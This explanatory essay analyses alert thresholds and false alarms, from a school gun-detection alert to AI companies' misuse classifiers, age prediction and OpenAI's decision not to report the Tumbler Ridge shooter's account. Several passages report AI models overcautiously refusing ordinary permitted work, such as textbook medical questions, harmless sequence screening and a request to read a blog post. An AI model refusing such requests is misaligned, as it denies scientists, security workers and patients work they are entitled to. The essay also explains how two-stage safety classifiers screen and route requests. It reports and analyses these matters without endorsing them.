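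The district's procedure also worked up to 7:06 p.m. The lawsuit, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), alleges that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, since a protocol existed and produced the right decision. But the design also sent the alert to the phones of people who had no role in that decision, and did not withdraw it after the cancellation. If that counts as part of the system, then the system worked as designed and the design was at fault.

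For the students, a system works if it warns of guns in time and doesn't bring armed police when there is no gun. It failed the first test at Antioch and the second at Kenwood, but the company says the software made no error in either case. The company's view is close to egocentric scoring because it judges each part of the system by whether that part did its own job, and nobody's job included the whole outcome.

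The district has retrained its staff, but retraining can't do much about an error this rare. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. The Banner reports that the district's staff have received thousands of alerts. If there were 3,000, each went to 15 people, and Kenwood was the only serious mistake, then people mishandled one notification in 45,000. Sending each alert to three people instead of 15 would cut the opportunities for a mistake by 80%.

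Alerting fewer people could do harm in a real attack, because a principal who hears immediately can lock the doors before the police arrive. The Lawyers' Committee proposes changes that would mostly avoid this problem. The system would automatically log cancellations with police dispatchers. Dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call had started with an AI alert. If the gun were real, the check would delay the response by a few seconds. At Kenwood, a dispatcher who checked would have found that reviewers had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it.

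## How do AI companies set filters for rare, dangerous uses of their models?

AI companies screen conversations for users who want a model's help with a biological weapon, a serious cyberattack or a shooting. Such users are extremely rare, but missing one could kill people who have never used the model. A false alarm usually falls on a legitimate user, often a scientist or a security worker, whose ordinary questions look most like the dangerous ones. It can also hurt third parties. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists could develop only by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom. A filter that blocked such work would delay treatment for patients.

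### How the filters work

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, and add separate classifiers that can block answers the model would otherwise give. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage filter for cybersecurity. A small classifier screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. Anything related to cybersecurity then goes to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

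The two stages need different thresholds. A false alarm at the first stage only uses computing time for a second check, but a dangerous conversation missed there never reaches the second classifier. Suppose the first stage flags 99% of dangerous conversations and 5% of harmless ones, and the second blocks 95% of the dangerous conversations and 2% of the harmless ones that it receives. Together they block 94% of dangerous conversations and only 0.1% of harmless ones.

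Somebody also has to decide what counts as dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), which is also a normal part of authorized security testing.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.
- Benign use, such as debugging.

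The Fable 5 filter was meant to block the first two categories, but it also blocked many low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic set a low threshold for blocking and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

### What the published error rates measure

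The table lists the main rates the two companies published in September 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran its own test of OpenAI's models.

| System and test | Harmful requests refused or answered safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards, SecureBio's biology test | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, SecureBio's biology test | 82.9% | 4.7% |
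| GPT-6 Astra without filters, OpenAI's biology test (severe requests) | 99.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 without filters, consumer app | 99.5% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 without filters, developer interface | 94.7% | 0% |

These rates can't be used to rank the companies, because the tests used different requests. Anthropic's covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, while OpenAI's combined artificial prompts, prompts from its testers and real traffic. The bottom three rows also measure only the model's own refusals. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests, but the production classifiers, which Anthropic says will block some benign requests, were switched off for that test.

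If one biology request in 10,000 is harmful and the rates in SecureBio's test hold in ordinary use, Astra, the stricter system, would answer about 17 fewer harmful requests per million than Sol and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if answering a harmful request is more than about 2,200 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Mass deaths would easily justify such a ratio, but OpenAI assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help, so each harmful answer accounts for only part of the harm of an attack.

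False alarms are much more common on some kinds of questions than on others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on an earlier version of its filters, reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and 26% on much harder ones from GPQA. If errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions would have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm at the first rate and 95% at the second. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors without becoming less robust, which suggests that better detection can reduce false alarms without allowing more misses.

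*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused on 83% of toxins and 38% of harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused on 76% of toxins and 7% of harmless sequences. The difference on toxins is within the margin of error, so Sonnet's extra refusals on harmless sequences came with little or no increase in refusals on toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused on no toxins at all. However, the task was itself a safety check, so a refusal also left the user without a verdict.

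None of these tests shows how often a filter misses a real attacker, because real attackers are too rare to provide the thousands of cases the 3/n rule requires.

### Sending a request to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, which was a milder response than refusal. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

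This adds a row to the cost matrix. Let R be the cost of refusing a harmless request and W the smaller cost of giving it a weaker answer. Let M be the harm from fully answering a dangerous request, and m the smaller harm from the weaker model's answer. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, rerouting is better than answering when

p > W / (W + M − m),

and refusing is better than rerouting when

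p > (R − W) / (R − W + m).

Suppose refusing a harmless request does 1 unit of harm and rerouting it does 0.1, while answering a dangerous request does 100,000 units and rerouting it does 100. If the company could only answer or refuse, it should refuse when the probability that a request is dangerous is above about 1 in 100,000. If it can also reroute, it should reroute above about 1 in 1,000,000 and refuse only above about 0.9%. The threshold for rerouting is about a tenth as high because rerouting a harmless request does a tenth as much harm as refusing it, so rerouting can lead to many more false alarms.

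No classifier is likely to estimate probabilities as low as one in a million reliably. The practical alternative is to reroute a whole subject, and Anthropic did roughly that when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused textbook cases of inherited metabolic disease and questions from medical exams, and notes that these don't resemble the dangerous example in Anthropic's announcement. The refusals probably resulted from the broader policy in the same announcement, under which most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8.

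Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but the rate could be much higher for biologists. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the filter rerouted all of them, the average could still be below 5%, but a biologist would hardly ever get the new model. Security workers had similar complaints. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM says in The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) that Fable rejected even a request to read a blog post.

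Rerouting prompts to a weaker model also has drawbacks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A scientist whose research needs the strongest model may get little use from the weaker model's answer. Developers who built Fable into their own products also had to set up the rerouting themselves, according to Anthropic's developer guide.

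Users also need to know when a filter has limited their request. At launch, Anthropic limited some requests about developing advanced AI models without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that hidden limits could be narrower and quicker to build, but called them "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible. Hidden limits may cause fewer false alarms, but each one does more harm because a researcher may rely on a poor answer without realizing that a better one was available.

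In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. If the new classifier is correctly letting those requests through, the great majority of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, so the figure alone doesn't show that the classifier improved.

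Both companies also vary the threshold by user. A request for a working exploit is much less likely to be malicious if it comes from a security team whose identity the company has checked. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks involving demonstration exploits under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under those for vetted defenders. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Varying the threshold is sensible because the base rate of misuse differs between groups, but the looser limits help only people who can pass the vetting.

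### Treating uncertain users as minors

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to somebody under 18 and restricts sensitive content for accounts it judges to be minors'. While developing it, OpenAI said it would take "the safer route" when unsure and treat the user as a minor. Cruise's cars similarly treated unidentified objects as possible people.

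An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can get the restrictions lifted by proving their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this may require sending an official ID or a selfie video to an outside company, Persona. A false alarm can therefore take away some of the adult's privacy as well as their access to features.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an error rate for the system, and complaints are a poor substitute. Adults stuck in the teenage version have a reason to complain, whereas a 15-year-old with an adult's access usually doesn't. According to OpenAI, parents can't correct that mistake either, because only the teenager can complete the age check, even if a parent has linked their account. The errors that remain after people have asked for corrections are therefore likely to be mostly teenagers classified as adults, which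 the policy was supposed to avoid.

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that predictions can change over time, so the system may suddenly move an adult from the adult version to the teenage one. To judge whether the threshold is right, the public would need to know what share of adults the system restricts, what share of minors it misses, and how many adults give up rather than provide an ID.

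### The account that OpenAI did not report

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a staff member at her former school. The Standard reports that another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company's fullest explanation of that decision is a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but didn't find "credible and imminent planning", which the company required for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered she had opened a second account.

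CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff considered referring the account to police. How strongly they argued for a referral is less certain. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by a law firm arguing the victims' case, cites the Wall Street Journal's report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, the province alleges in a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026 that safety staff recommended a referral and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. No court has ruled on these allegations.

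The exact threshold is also unclear. O'Leary's letter refers to planning that is both credible and imminent, while The Standard quotes the company as requiring a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". A credible plan for an attack months later would meet only the second wording.

OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary says that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to refer an account, that mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. The letter says the work with experts began "several months ago", so at least some of it seems to have preceded the shooting. It doesn't mention any review of accounts that the company had banned under the old rule. A company that lowers its threshold can also apply the new one to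 old cases, which here might have led to a referral before the shooting.

### How sure should a company be before it calls the police?

The privacy argument for a high threshold is that a chatbot has so many users that even a low error rate would lead the company to report many harmless people. Suppose that ChatGPT has 300 million users, 300 of whom reveal that they are planning serious violence. If the company reports 90% of them and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the rest, it reports 270 dangerous people and about 30,000 harmless ones. Some of the harmless people are writing crime novels, and others have violent thoughts that they will never act on. The Kenwood case shows how a visit from armed police could go wrong. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that they know might report them, and the company then loses its chance to calm them down or direct them to help.

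The victims' argument is that the people at the school were third parties who had no say in this and gained nothing from the privacy of the attacker's conversations. The ban did little for them either. It enforced OpenAI's rules on its own service, but left a potentially violent person free to act and didn't even keep her off ChatGPT.

The threshold rule helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a referral about somebody planning to kill eight people has a 10% chance of stopping the attack, and so saves 0.8 lives on average. If a needless referral is a thousandth as bad as a death, the company should report anyone whose chance of being a real attacker is above about 0.12%. A threshold of 50% would be right only if a needless referral were as bad as 0.8 deaths. OpenAI has never expressed its threshold as a probability, but "credible and imminent" sounds much closer to 50% than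 to 0.12%.

This doesn't show that 0.12% is the right threshold. Among referrals just above that level, about 800 would be needless for each genuine one. Police who received thousands of them would soon give each one little attention, so the chance of stopping an attack would fall below 10%. The estimate also leaves out the effect on users who stop seeking help. Even so, a needless referral would have to be extraordinarily harmful to justify waiting until violence was more likely than not.

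The imminence requirement is harder to defend than the credibility requirement. Distant plans are less certain because people change their minds, but a probability estimate would already include that uncertainty. Warnings are also most useful when there is time to act, as Corso and colleagues found for aircraft on a collision course. A warning at the time of the ban would have given the police more than seven months to investigate before the shooting, though nobody knows whether they would have found grounds to intervene.

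A milder response could also help. OpenAI's letter describes two main responses to a dangerous account, a ban and a police referral, along with efforts to direct distressed users to local support. A conversation with a mental-health team would do much less harm to an innocent person than a police visit, so a company could justify a lower threshold for it. But this would require a service willing to accept such referrals and a way to reach users whom the company may know only by an email address.

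### Do the company's costs match everyone else's?

A company that reports too many users loses customers and its reputation for privacy. If it reports too few, most of the harm falls on other people. British Columbia says it has had to pay for a replacement school and mental-health care, and it is suing for damages. OpenAI has been harmed too, and Altman has apologized, though DW reports that the province's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient".

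Liability narrows this gap, but only for misses that people discover and can prove. Suppose half of misses come to light and courts award full damages for a fifth of those. The company then pays for a tenth of the harm on average. If it bears the full cost of needless referrals and considers only its own costs, its threshold will be up to ten times too high. No company could pay the damages for a biological attack that killed millions, so the gap would be even larger in that case.

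Commercial interests can also produce too many false alarms. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Broad filters let it sell the model for other uses without that delay, though biologists got most of the false alarms. They could still use the older model, so the launch left them no worse off. But patients who might benefit from faster research had no influence over how long the filters stayed broad. Anthropic also charges for certain requests that its biology filter blocks before the model produces any output, so some users pay for false alarms, though it says that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates.

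Outsiders can't easily check how a company weighs these harms. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without the conversations, the public can't tell whether the reviewers misjudged a case that met the company's threshold or correctly applied a threshold that was too high. More training might help reviewers avoid misjudgments, but the company would have to change a threshold that was too high.
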